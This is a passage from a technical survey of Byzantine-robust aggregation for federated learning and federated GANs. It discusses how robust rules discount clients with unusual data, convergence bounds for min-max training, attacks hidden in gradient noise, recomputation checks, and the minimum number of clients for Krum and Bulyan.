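Federated GANs more often aggregate parameters or pixel gradients than odds, so the calculation is only a guide for them. The aggregated discriminator would probably learn as if the real data lacked the rare class and reject generated examples of it, which would train the generator to avoid that class. Clients holding that class could then tell real images from generated ones more easily, and their updates might become even less like the others', which would lead the aggregator to discount them further. This whole sequence is inference, because no published study appears to have measured this loss of diversity under a robust aggregator. FID might hardly change if the class were small, so a direct test would use a separately trained classifier to count the generated images in each class.

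### Which clients lose influence

Robust aggregation can reduce the influence of large honest clients as well as small ones. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, compared eight aggregation rules on medical data, keeping the real division of the data among four or six hospitals or regions. Without attackers, the medians and the trimmed mean gave the least influence to clients whose updates lay farthest from the rest. On heart disease records, that was the smallest hospital, with 30 patients. On skin lesion images, it was the largest centre, which held 53% of the training data but received less than half of an equal share of influence under the coordinate-wise median. Balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 44.3% with that median, compared with 49.6% with unweighted averaging.

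On the heart data, however, the median slightly outperformed unweighted averaging. Weighting clients by the size of their data sets did not solve the problem on the skin images, where the largest centre held more than half of the total weight and the weighted median therefore returned that centre's update. Malkani used linear models, with fixed image features for the skin data, so the percentages may not carry over to deep networks, let alone GANs.

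### Misjudging the number of malicious clients

Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of malicious clients, but *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that the server knows this number. *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that when no client is malicious, a rule's worst-case error grows with the number of malicious clients it can tolerate.

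Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extended the analysis to cases with attackers. Let n be the number of clients, f the true number of malicious ones and $\hat{f}$ the number the rule is built to tolerate. If $\hat{f}$ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large and training can diverge. If it is high enough, the best possible worst-case error is proportional to

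$$\frac{\hat{f}}{n - f - \hat{f}}$$

times the spread of the honest updates. In the example with ten clients, f = 0 and $\hat{f}$ = 2, so the fraction is 0.25. The honest updates have an average squared distance of 4 from their mean, and 0.25 × 4 = 1 is exactly the squared error made by returning 0 instead of 1.

Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent; random guessing scores about 10.

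| Malicious clients expected | Very different data, none malicious | Very different data, four malicious | Similar data, none malicious | Similar data, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 10.01 | 80.24 | 10.01 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 11.46 | 78.28 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 54.58 | 77.93 | 75.80 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 43.69 | 77.87 | 74.02 |

When four clients were malicious, accuracy collapsed if the server expected only three. If it expected seven, accuracy fell by about 11 points when clients' data were very different and by 2 when they were similar. Overestimating the number of attackers is therefore safer than underestimating it, but when clients' data differ greatly, it lowers accuracy even if nobody attacks. With very different data and a server that expected four attackers, accuracy was higher with the attackers present than without them. This is probably because their noise supplied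 many of the extreme values that the rule discards, so it discarded fewer honest ones.

In a GAN, overestimating the number of malicious clients could reduce diversity as well as accuracy, because the extra trimming may remove values from the only clients with a rare class.

### Federated GANs on differing data without attackers

All these drawbacks get worse as honest updates differ more, and in federated GANs those differences can disrupt training even under plain averaging. In early experiments, Fan and Liu found that the more unevenly they divided the classes among clients, the worse the GAN became. With moderately uneven data, six clients still did better than two, but with highly uneven data, adding clients made the result worse. They suggest that clients' parameters drift apart faster when there are more clients.

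*Decentralized Learning of Generative Adversarial Networks from Non-iid Data* (2019) tested a simpler case in which each client's data came from a different bell curve. Its two proposed methods learned several of the curves, while the baselines failed completely. *MULTI-FLGANs* (2022) still described federated GANs on differing data as unstable and vulnerable to mode collapse. *Generative Data Augmentation for Non-IID Problem in Decentralized Clinical Machine Learning* (2022) noted that existing methods could not guarantee convergence on such data.

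Recent designs cope better with differing client data, partly by averaging less of the model. In *FedGenSC*, Abou Fares, Al Kakoun and colleagues (2026) used a GAN to correct representations of sentences before sending them over a noisy radio channel. When ten clients held different text, averaging their discriminators lowered BLEU-1, a score for how many words of the original sentence survive, by 61.8% at one noise level. On clearer channels, the system did worse than one with no GAN. They explain that discriminators trained on different data learn incompatible boundaries between real and generated samples, so their average may not suit any client. Their method instead averages only the generators, and each client trains a new discriminator every round and then discards it.

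Fan and Liu got their best results by sharing both networks, but their clients had similar data. The two findings are compatible if averaging discriminators helps when clients' data are similar and hurts when they differ, although one experiment used images and the other text. Abou Fares and colleagues also give a generator less weight when its client's text is unlike the average, so even a method designed for differing data can discount clients with unusual data.

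Another way to avoid incompatible discriminators is to train without any. In *PRISM*, Seo, Han and Yoo (2025) attribute the poor results of earlier federated GANs on clients with very different data to the instability of GANs. Their clients instead train a generator to match the mean and covariance of real images' features, as computed by a pretrained classifier. They report better results than GAN-based methods, both when clients' data are similar and when they differ. Each client minimises a single loss, which is the setting most robust aggregators were designed for.

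GANs themselves have also improved. *A Distributed Generative AI Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Domain Environments* (2025) gave handwritten digits to 50 clients and pictures of clothing to another 50. In each group, 30 clients had no examples from two to four of the classes. Its GAN scored about 1.1 times as high as the best competing method and up to twice as high as the others. None of these three recent experiments included malicious clients.

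### Ways to reduce the cost

In Karimireddy and colleagues' experiment with uneven classes, averaging random pairs of updates before aggregation, called bucketing, raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 80.36% to 95.59% and the geometric median's from 82.60% to 97.34%. Small federations can seldom use bucketing. Malkani points out that no valid bucketing exists for four clients with one attacker or six clients with two. With six clients and one attacker, bucketing leaves only three averages to aggregate.

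Bucketing also helps against the mimic attack, devised by Karimireddy and colleagues, which exploits differences between clients by having every malicious client copy the same honest client's updates. No filter can identify the copies as malicious, but they make that client's data look more common than it is. With 5 malicious clients among 25 and clients holding different data, plain averaging reached 92.73%, the geometric median 78.93% and Krum 37.33%. Bucketing raised the geometric median to 91.17% but Krum to only 53.15%.

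With momentum, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. This smooths out the noise from random batches and makes attacks that hide in that noise easier to resist, but it doesn't remove the differences that come from the clients' data. In a GAN, the running average would also include gradients computed against older versions of the opposing network, and it is unclear how much that would matter.

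Centred clipping shrinks unusual updates instead of discarding them. Before averaging, the server takes any update that lies farther than a chosen radius from a reference point, such as the previous aggregate, and moves it toward that point until it is at the radius. With a reference of 0 and a radius of 2, the two rare clients in the example would each count as 2 and the result would be 0.4. A radius of 5 would preserve the mean of 1 but let each malicious client move the result by up to 0.5. The radius is hard to choose because the right value depends on how much honest updates differ. In Malkani's tests without attackers, unweighted clipping stayed within 0.2 points of unweighted averaging on two data sets and beat it on the third.

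Clustering groups similar updates, so a server could recognise the two clients with rare data as a small group instead of two outliers. It would still have to decide whether to trust that group, because two colluding attackers can also send similar updates. Zafar and colleagues note that several clustering defences assume that honest clients form one coherent cluster, which is not true when some of them hold rare data.

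A server with some trusted data can check clients' updates against it. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 labelled examples of each class to compute the update that each class alone would produce. An honest client's update should be roughly a mixture of these, even if the client holds only one rare class, so the server rejects updates that fit no such mixture or are implausibly large. Across the paper's classifier experiments, the method rejected at most 9.7% of honest updates from clients with high losses. But the server needs real examples of a rare class to protect it, and a federation may exist because such examples are scarce.

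### Why some cost remains

An attacker's update can look just like that of an honest client with rare data, which limits how accurate training as a whole can be, as it does for a single round of aggregation. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training algorithm, there are cases in which the error is at least of order δζ², however long training runs. Here δ is again the malicious share, and ζ² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ because of their data.

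They also found an exception for models large enough to fit every client's data at once. All honest gradients then shrink to zero at the solution, so honest clients come to agree and an attacker stands out. Large classifiers may come close to this, but judging by the GAN objective, an ordinary GAN probably would not. At the ideal solution, the generator matches the pooled data of all the hospitals. A hospital that sees mostly children could still distinguish its own images from that mixture, so its discriminator's gradient would not shrink to zero, however large the networks were.

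A conditional GAN might avoid this if the clients differ only in how many images of each class they hold. Each client would need to request generated images in the same class proportions as its own data. At the ideal solution, its real and generated images would then have the same distribution, and its gradient would be zero.

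## What can be guaranteed when some clients in a min-max problem are malicious?

A bound on the error of one aggregation round does not show how close training gets to a solution. For models that minimise one loss, researchers have largely answered that question. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), for example, gives lower bounds on the error that malicious clients can cause and methods that match them. For min-max problems, most of the theory comes from two papers, by Adibi and colleagues (2022) and Tupitsa and colleagues (2023). Both prove that training can get close to the solution despite malicious clients, under assumptions that real GANs mostly violate.

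### Extragradient with a trimmed mean

Adibi and colleagues apply a trimmed mean at both stages of the extragradient method, the trial step and the actual update. The clients draw new samples for each stage. If a step leaves the allowed region, the server moves to the nearest point inside it.

Their trimmed mean differs from the simple version, which discards the extreme values. For each parameter, the server splits the clients' values into two halves and sorts one half to find a low and a high cut-off. In the other half, it moves any value beyond a cut-off back to that cut-off, and then averages. The cut-offs lie a fraction ε from each end of the sorted values, where

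$$\varepsilon = 8\delta + \frac{24\ln(4/p)}{n}$$

Here δ is the malicious share, n is the number of clients and p is the probability of failure that the server accepts. At δ = 1/16 the first term alone equals one half, so the two cut-offs meet in the middle. The guarantee therefore holds only if the malicious share is below 1/16, which means a federation needs at least 17 clients to tolerate one malicious client.

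The proof assumes that the objective is convex in one player's parameters and concave in the other's, that both stay in bounded regions, and that all honest clients draw data from the same distribution. After T rounds with step size η, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the duality gap is at most

$$\frac{D^2}{\eta T} + \tilde{O}\left(\sigma D\left(\sqrt{\delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\right)$$

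where D is the diameter of the region, σ measures the noise in an honest client's gradient, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. The bound applies to the average of all the trial points.

The first part shrinks as training continues, but the second does not depend on T, so it sets a floor. If B of the n clients are malicious, δ is B/n, and √δ is √B times 1/√n. One malicious client therefore adds about as much to the floor as the honest clients' noise does, and nine add about three times as much.

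For objectives with curvature of at least μ in both players, the squared distance from the solution shrinks exponentially, down to a floor of order (σD/μ)(√δ + 1/√n). The rate is e^(−Tμ/4L), where L limits how fast the gradients can change. (The paper prints the ratio of μ to L upside down, but its proof requires this form.)

The theorems also require at least 48 ln(16dT²) clients, where d is the larger player's number of parameters and T is the number of rounds. That is about 1,020 clients for 100 parameters and 1,024 rounds, and about 1,900 for a million parameters and 100,000 rounds. Adibi and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable for systems with thousands of devices, but it excludes a federation of ten hospitals.

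The method may work with fewer clients than the proof requires. In a simulation of a game with ten parameters per player, 6% of the 100 clients were malicious. The proof's formula would require 244 clients for even a single round of this game. Ordinary extragradient diverged, while the robust version settled near the solution, though it ended up farther away when a larger share of clients was malicious or there was more noise.

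### A bound for any robust aggregator

Tupitsa and colleagues removed the requirements that the malicious share be very small, the number of clients large and the data identical. They combine both networks' parameters into one vector w and define F(w) as the generator's gradient followed by the negative of the discriminator's. A step along −F(w) then moves each network in the direction that improves its own objective, and the solution w* is the point where F(w*) = 0. This kind of problem is called a variational inequality.

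In their simplest method, every client sends a noisy estimate of F, and the server applies a (δ, c)-robust aggregator and takes one step of size η. After T steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_T - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{\eta\mu}{2}\right)^T\|w_0 - w^*\|^2 + \frac{2\eta\sigma^2}{\mu h} + \frac{2\eta A}{\mu} + \frac{A}{\mu^2}$$

where h is the number of honest clients and A stands for cδ(24σ² + 12ζ²). The noise σ² is the variance of a client's gradient from one random batch to the next. The heterogeneity ζ² is the average squared distance between an honest client's full gradient and the mean of all the honest ones.

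The constant μ measures how strongly F pulls towards the solution. Quasi-strong monotonicity requires the inner product of F(w) with w − w* to be at least μ times the squared distance ‖w − w*‖² for every w. In the curved game from the earlier examples, the inner product is exactly 0.1 times the squared distance, so μ = 0.1. In the game xy, the inner product is always zero because the gradients only move the players around the solution, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

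A second condition, star-cocoercivity, requires the inner product to be at least ‖F(w)‖²/ℓ for some constant ℓ. This excludes problems in which large gradients are nearly perpendicular to the direction of the solution. The step size can be at most 1/(2ℓ), which is about 0.05 in the curved game.

| Term | What causes it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| $(1-\eta\mu/2)^T$ times the squared starting distance | The starting point | More steps |
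| $2\eta\sigma^2/(\mu h)$ | Noise in honest gradients | Smaller steps, larger batches or more honest clients |
| $2\eta A/\mu$ | Random variation in the aggregator's error | Smaller steps; larger batches for the σ² part |
| $A/\mu^2$ | Aggregator error that persists from step to step | Larger batches, for the σ² part only |

The last row, cδ(24σ² + 12ζ²)/μ², is the error that neither longer training nor smaller steps can remove. Apart from constants, it is the largest squared error the aggregator can make in one round, divided by μ². A constant error of 0.5 with μ = 0.1 gives 0.25/0.01 = 25, which matches the earlier example of plain minimisation, where the error moved one parameter by 5. In the curved game, the same error moved the players by only about 0.5, a squared distance of 0.25. The last row is thus a worst case over all problems with the same μ, and the remaining error can be much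 smaller in a strongly coupled game.

The formula can give a value too large to be useful. Even with c = 1, it gives 1,200 when σ² = 2, ζ² = 1, δ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, which corresponds to a distance of about 35 from the solution. The formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter.

A batch four times as large has a quarter of the variance, so in this example 24σ² falls from 48 to 12. But 12ζ² stays at 12, so the sum 24σ² + 12ζ² falls only from 60 to 24. Another fourfold increase brings the sum to 15, and no batch size brings it below 12. Even if σ were zero, training would still stop at a distance of order √(cδ)ζ/μ, which matches a known lower bound.

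Clients with little data soon reach the largest batch they can use. A hospital with 30 patients could use all 30 records in every step, so the only remaining noise would come from the generator's random inputs. However, the peculiarities of those 30 records would then count towards ζ instead of σ.

When clients' data are identical, this bound improves faster with batch size than the one by Adibi and colleagues. Its floor on the squared distance is proportional to σ², so batches four times as large cut it to a quarter. The same reduction takes batches 16 times as large in their bound, where the floor is proportional to σ.

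Tupitsa and colleagues also analysed extragradient with any robust aggregator. Their analysis replaces star-cocoercivity with just a limit on how fast F can change. But the same remainder appears, multiplied by 16, which fits the earlier finding that looking ahead does not correct a constant error.

### Attacks that hide in the noise

The σ² part of the remainder comes from attackers who exploit random variation between honest gradients. Two such attacks are standard in experiments. In inner-product manipulation, the malicious clients send a vector that points against the honest average, scaled so that the aggregate may point the wrong way without looking extreme. In "a little is enough", they estimate the mean and spread of the honest values for each parameter, then all send a value slightly off the mean but well inside the spread.

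A malicious client can send updates that look like ordinary noise in any one round but whose effects accumulate. Suppose an honest client's value for one parameter has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 rounds, the noise partly cancels and typically sums to about 10 in either direction. A malicious client that shifts its value by −0.5 every round adds a total of −50.

A server that keeps a record for each client could detect this, but the standard aggregators use only the current round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no such method can guarantee reaching the solution, even when all clients have the same data. More precisely, for any method whose result stays the same when clients swap identities from round to round, there is a minimisation problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least order δσ²/μ. On CIFAR-10, every memoryless robust aggregator they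 tested, including centred clipping, lost substantial accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack.

Memory helps only if clients keep the same identities. If attackers could appear under new names each round, the same limit would apply to every algorithm. Registering clients in advance prevents this. In a federation of phones, though, a phone that takes part only once still has no history to check.

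### Client momentum

Client momentum gives the server the memory it needs. The running average that client i sends is

$$m_i^t = (1-\alpha)\,m_i^{t-1} + \alpha\, g_i^t$$

where $g_i^t$ is its latest gradient and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the variance of the noise settles at about one nineteenth of its original value. The honest updates become about 4.4 times less spread out, while a constant malicious shift remains as large as before, so it becomes easier to see.

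For non-convex minimisation, the setting of most neural networks, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum with a robust aggregator can reach any desired accuracy at any batch size when clients' data are identical. Accuracy here means how close the loss's gradient is to zero, so the result may be a flat point that is not the best solution. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) allows clients' data to differ and proves that momentum reduces the part of the error caused by noise. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies momentum twice, which roughly halves the variance again when the weight on new gradients is small. This method also needs no large batches.

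For min-max problems, the corresponding theorem is much weaker. Tupitsa and colleagues proved only that momentum reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The remainder in their bound is

$$\frac{4c\delta(24\sigma^2+12\zeta^2)}{\mu^2\alpha^2}$$

With α = 0.1, this is 400 times the remainder without momentum. The bound gives no theoretical reason to use momentum, but because it is only an upper bound, it does not mean that momentum makes training 400 times worse.

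The proof for minimisation does not carry over because it tracks the loss. If $e_t$ is the error in the combined update, then for a small enough step

$$f(w_{t+1}) \le f(w_t) - \frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla f(w_t)\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\|e_t\|^2$$

Only the size of the error matters here, so attackers do no extra harm by choosing its direction. Momentum makes the error small, and the loss keeps falling until the gradient is about as small as the error.

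The two players in a min-max problem have no common loss to track. The proof has to follow the distance to the solution instead, and there the error contributes the term

$$-2\eta\,\langle e_t,\, w_t - w^*\rangle$$

Noise from honest clients averages to zero, but a robust aggregator's error may not, because attackers can push in the same direction every round. Tupitsa and colleagues point out that even for convex minimisation, the best existing analysis of momentum requires errors that average to zero.

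Momentum can also make a game diverge under settings where minimisation converges. In the curved game with μ = 0.1 and step size 0.1, training converges without momentum. If honest clients use momentum with α = 0.1, the distance from the solution eventually grows by about 2.6% per step, even with no attacker present. This happens because momentum uses old gradients, and as the players circle the solution, an old gradient points partly outwards from their new position. Reducing the step size to 0.01 restores convergence, but training is then very slow. Plain minimisation of (μ/2)(x² + y²) converges with the original step size and the same momentum.

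These results do not rule out that momentum can reach the solution of a min-max problem. When clients have the same data, averaging over time makes their updates more alike in a game too, so a better proof might remove the floor. Tupitsa and colleagues say they do not know whether this is possible.

Momentum worked better in the experiments than the theorem suggests. On games with quadratic objectives, it outperformed the other methods that do not check clients' work, including the one by Adibi and colleagues. However, the comparison put that method at a disadvantage, because 20 of the 150 clients were malicious, more than twice the share its guarantee allows.

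### Checking clients' computations

A server can have another client recompute an update instead of judging whether it looks plausible. Tupitsa and colleagues proved convergence to any accuracy without large batches only for this approach. It requires all clients to have access to the same data and the server to know the random seeds that determine which samples each client uses.

At each step, the clients compute their gradients and the server averages them without a robust aggregator. The server accepts the average only if it is within a set distance of most clients' gradients. Otherwise, all clients draw new samples and repeat the step. This test limits the damage from an attack that nobody has yet detected.

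The server then picks some clients at random to check others. Each checker receives the seed and model from the previous step, recomputes the other client's gradient and compares it with the one that client submitted. Checkers do not contribute to the average while checking. Attackers may know everything else about the system, but they do not know in advance when someone will check them.

If the two results differ, the server removes both clients. It can't tell which one lied, because a malicious checker could falsely accuse an honest client. Two honest clients with the same data and seed would get the same result, so each mismatch removes at least one malicious client and at most one honest one. With ten clients, two of them malicious, two mismatches in the worst case remove both malicious clients and two honest ones, leaving six honest clients.

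Removing only the accused client would let attackers eliminate honest clients one after another without being removed themselves, while removing only the checker would leave any attacker who got caught in the training.

If B of n clients are malicious and m clients check others at each step, the expected number of steps with an attack is at most nB/m, however long training lasts. With ten clients, two of them malicious, and one check per step, this bound is 20 steps. Because the damage is finite, later training can repair it. Every term in the convergence bound except the one for the starting point includes the step size, so smaller steps can reduce the error as far as needed.

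In this basic version, adding clients makes the bound worse because each attacker is checked less often. Tupitsa and colleagues correct this by running training in stages, each starting from the average result of the previous one. Reaching high accuracy then takes fewer steps as the number of honest clients grows. With few malicious clients and few checks, the method matches the known rate for training without attackers.

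The main objection to checking gradients by recomputing them is that federated learning exists so that clients do not have to share data. One hospital can't recompute another's gradient without seeing its patients' records. Karimireddy and colleagues likewise note that earlier defences based on redundant computation suit data centres but not data spread among untrusted participants. Checks are better suited to strangers pooling computing power to train a model on public data. Even then, honest computers can round numbers differently, so a real system would have to tolerate some discrepancies, which attackers could exploit.

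### A test on a distributed GAN

Tupitsa and colleagues also tested checks on a GAN trained to generate CIFAR-10 images. Two of the ten clients were malicious, and each client used batches of 64 images. They compared the checks with a geometric median applied to averages of two clients each. The two malicious clients could spoil at most two of these five averages, so they could not control a majority.

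The training procedure was closer to ordinary GAN practice than to the theorems. The clients used Adam, and the discriminator used spectral normalisation, which limits how quickly its output can change as the image changes. Clients sent Adam's parameter updates instead of raw gradients. A client checking another client had to restore the earlier state of both the model and the optimiser.

The experiments tested three aggregation schedules. Combining updates after every generator or discriminator step made the GAN converge much more slowly. Combining them after several full rounds of generator and discriminator steps gave better performance, but each check took longer. The reported results are for the schedule in between, with one aggregation after each full round. The other two schedules reportedly suggested similar gains from checks.

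The experiments compared the methods with no attack and under the label-flipping, inner-product manipulation and "a little is enough" attacks. The stated objective has no class labels, so label flipping presumably meant training the discriminator with real images marked as generated and generated images marked as real.

Checks improved FID, measured on 50,000 images, most of all against the "a little is enough" attack. The theory would predict this, because a geometric median has trouble with malicious updates that lie within the spread of honest ones, whereas recomputation detects a wrong update of any size. With no attack, checks only slightly affected the speed of convergence. The FID results appear as curves over training, and the text doesn't state final scores or the size of the improvement.

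The evidence has other limits. Each setting ran only once because the simulation took so much computation and the researchers considered the benefits obvious. GAN results can vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence for small differences, but better evidence for large ones. The experiment did not include client momentum as a separate method or the algorithm by Adibi and colleagues. Adam does keep a running average on each client, so the updates that the geometric median combined carried some information from earlier steps. Above all, the experiment could not show how checks perform when clients hold different private data, because the checks would then be impossible.

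A smaller experiment gives some indication of how momentum might have done. It trained a digit classifier on MNIST against a second player that chose one noise pattern to add to every image. With 4 of 20 clients malicious, checks performed best on average over three runs, and momentum was a close second. The second player had only one parameter per pixel, so the result may not extend to a full discriminator.

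### Assumptions that real GANs break

Quasi-strong monotonicity allows only one solution, because it requires the inner product to be positive at every other point, and the inner product is zero wherever F is zero. Neural networks have many equivalent solutions, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the output. Tupitsa and colleagues note that they assume a unique solution for simplicity and could relax this assumption. The condition might also hold in a small region around one solution, but the guarantee would then apply only if training started in that region and never left it.

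Even a very simple GAN can fail a condition weaker than quasi-strong monotonicity. *New Classes of Non-monotone Variational Inequality Problems Solvable via Proximal Gradient* (2025) describes a toy GAN in which, for every candidate solution w*, the inner product of F(w) with w − w* is negative at some w. At those points, the gradients push training away from w*. Quasi-strong monotonicity requires the inner product to be positive everywhere except at the solution, so this GAN cannot satisfy it. The theory by Adibi and colleagues does not cover ordinary GANs either, because a neural network's objective is generally not convex or concave in its parameters.

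Both theories also assume that gradient noise has finite variance. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises*, consider noise with fairly common extreme values more realistic. Arjovsky and Bottou's result about infinite variance under the non-saturating loss suggests that GANs may have this problem, though the result rests on a strong assumption. Infinite variance would make σ² infinite and the bounds meaningless. Spectral normalisation is only a partial remedy, because it controls how the discriminator responds to changes in an image, while the theorems concern how gradients respond to changes in the parameters.

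The theorems also assume that all clients compute gradients at the same point and that the server updates both players together. In FedGAN, clients take many local steps, and their networks drift apart before the server combines them. This drift makes honest updates differ more, and ζ does not measure it because ζ compares gradients at a shared point.

### Extensions from 2025

No later work appears to have proved that client momentum reaches any accuracy in min-max problems, or that a robust aggregator works for GANs under realistic assumptions. Researchers have instead extended the theory to related problems. For example, *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (2025) presents an algorithm for games between groups of agents, some of which may be malicious.

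The closest extension is to bilevel problems, where one set of parameters must be the best response to another. A min-max problem is the special case in which the best response is the one that most hurts the first player. Maralappanavar and Bharath (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust and Hessian-Free Federated Bilevel Optimization*, turn such a problem into the minimisation of a single function,

$$f(x,y) + \lambda\left[g(x,y) - \min_{y'} g(x,y')\right]$$

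Here f is the main objective, g is the responding player's loss, and λ sets the penalty for responding badly. The server aggregates gradients with bucketing and a geometric median. For a GAN, x would be the generator, y would be the discriminator, and g would be −f.

Their method allows clients to have different data and g to be nonconvex, but g must have no flat points except at its minimum, and it is not clear that a discriminator's loss would meet this condition. The remaining error is of order δ(ζ_f² + λ²ζ_g²), where the two ζ terms measure how much honest clients differ on f and on g. A larger λ keeps the second player closer to its best response, but raising it from 1 to 10 multiplies the contribution of ζ_g² by 100. The server also has to run several rounds of robust aggregation to estimate the best response before each main update, which for a GAN would mean training an extra discriminator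 every time.

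## Does robust aggregation of GANs need more clients?

Adibi and colleagues' theorem requires about a thousand clients, far more than most groups of hospitals could gather. The idea that GANs need many clients also comes from an experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested most of their aggregation rules with 100 clients, but used 1,000 for a rule they call "GAN", because "GAN needs a large amount of training data". In both cases the clients were training an image classifier. The GAN was part of the server's aggregation rule and was trained on the clients' updates. The experiment therefore concerns how many updates this rule needs, not how many clients it takes to train a GAN safely.

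### A GAN that estimates the average update

In a GAN-based aggregator, a generator learns to imitate client updates, and a discriminator compares the imitations with the updates clients sent. The server then takes the generator's mean as its estimate of the mean of the honest clients' updates.

Two restrictions make this estimate robust. First, the discriminator is a small network whose output for any update lies between 0 and 1. The generator tries to match the discriminator's average output on imitations to its average output on the clients' updates. If 200 of 1,000 clients are malicious, they can change the average on the clients' updates by at most 0.2, however extreme their updates are. Second, the generator may only produce updates whose variance stays below a limit σ² in every direction.

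Suppose all the honest updates are at 0 and the malicious fifth are at R. A generator that copied this pattern exactly would have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × R², or 0.16R², so it would stay within the limit only if R is at most 2.5σ. Its mean would then be wrong by at most 0.5σ. If the malicious updates were farther away, the generator could copy only a smaller share of them, and its mean would shift less.

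The rule needs many clients because each client supplies only one training example per round. Zhu and colleagues split the classifier's parameters into groups of 100 and ran the rule on each group, so with 1,000 clients the rule had ten examples per dimension. By their analysis, the rule's sampling error falls with the fourth root of the number of clients, so halving the error takes 16 times as many clients. A rule whose error falls with the square root would need four times as many.

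The two main competing rules were filtering and no-regret. Filtering finds the direction in which the updates vary most, reduces the weight of those farthest out in that direction, and repeats this until no direction has too much variance. No-regret changes the weights more gradually and caps each client's weight. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, both rules performed well against every attack, while each of the older rules failed against at least one.

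In a test on MNIST with 1,000 clients, 200 of them malicious, the GAN-based aggregator did worse than filtering and no-regret, both without an attack and with one designed to defeat the trimmed mean. The GAN-based aggregator usually ran faster, but it was sensitive to its settings, which Zhu and colleagues say makes it hard to deploy.

The two experiments can't isolate the effect of adding clients, because the learning rate and the variance limit also changed. They do suggest that a larger pool is no benefit in itself. When nobody attacked, Krum's disadvantage was greater with 1,000 clients than with 100, probably because the same data was split among more clients. Krum returns the update of a single client, and each client's share of MNIST's 60,000 training images would have fallen from 600 to 60.

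Newer defences also use generators to protect classifiers. Zafar and colleagues train a generator on the server, guided by the current classifier, and test clients' updates on its samples. In *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026), clients train generators by flow matching, a way of learning to turn noise gradually into realistic data. The server merges these generators to screen the clients' classifiers.

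### Minimum numbers for the standard rules

When clients do train a GAN, the minimum number of clients depends on the aggregation rule. Krum scores each client's update by its distance to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones. Up to f of those neighbours may be malicious, so n must be at least 2f + 3 to ensure that at least one is honest.

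*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) introduced Bulyan, a rule that needs more clients because it filters twice. Bulyan addresses a weakness of distance-based rules in large models. Suppose honest updates differ from their mean by about 1 in each of a million parameters. An attacker can send the honest mean with one parameter changed by about 1,000, and this update will be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. Bulyan first selects n − 2f updates with a rule such as Krum. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median, which removes a large change to a single parameter.

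*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives the minimum number of clients as 2f + 3 for Krum and 4f + 3 for Bulyan, where f is the number of malicious clients. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fixing by Mixing* that the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean need only an honest majority.

| Malicious clients | Median or trimmed mean | Krum | Bulyan |
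|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| 20 | 41 | 43 | 83 |

A four-client study of medical images with one attacker, described in the next section, is too small for either Krum or Bulyan. Tupitsa and colleagues' GAN experiment has ten clients, including two attackers, which is enough for Krum but one client too few for Bulyan. The minimum number of clients depends only on how many are malicious, so it is the same whether the updates come from a classifier, a generator or a discriminator.

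To see what can go wrong below the minimum, suppose three honest hospitals send 0, 1 and 5, with a mean of 2, and an attacker sends 5.1. With four clients, Krum counts only one neighbour for each update. The closest pair is 5 and 5.1, so Krum returns one of them. The attacker can nearly copy any hospital's update to make Krum return either that update or the copy. If the updates were generators, all four clients would continue from a single hospital's generator or the attacker's near copy. The median and the trimmed mean would both return 3, which is also wrong but much closer to 2.

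Bucketing is impossible with four clients and one attacker, but *Fixing by Mixing*, by Allouah and colleagues, proposes nearest neighbour mixing, which works for any malicious minority. It replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, before the server applies a robust rule. In the example, 0 and 1 both become 2, while 5 and 5.1 both become 3.7. Krum would then return 2 or 3.7 instead of 5 or 5.1.

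Having more than the minimum number of clients does not guarantee that Krum works well. The original proof by Blanchard and colleagues also requires the true gradient to be large compared with the typical noise in an honest client's gradient. By their formula, the true gradient must be more than 6 times as large as the noise for ten clients with two attackers, about 36 times for 100 clients with 20 attackers, and about 330 times for 1,000 clients with 200. Larger batches make this condition easier to meet, because the noise falls with the square root of the batch size.

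The formula seems to imply that Krum gets worse as the number of clients grows, even when the malicious share stays the same. *Fixing by Mixing*, a newer analysis of a slightly modified Krum, gives an error bound that depends on the number of clients only through the malicious share. The worsening in the formula therefore probably comes more from the older proof than from Krum itself.

### When the server draws only some of the clients

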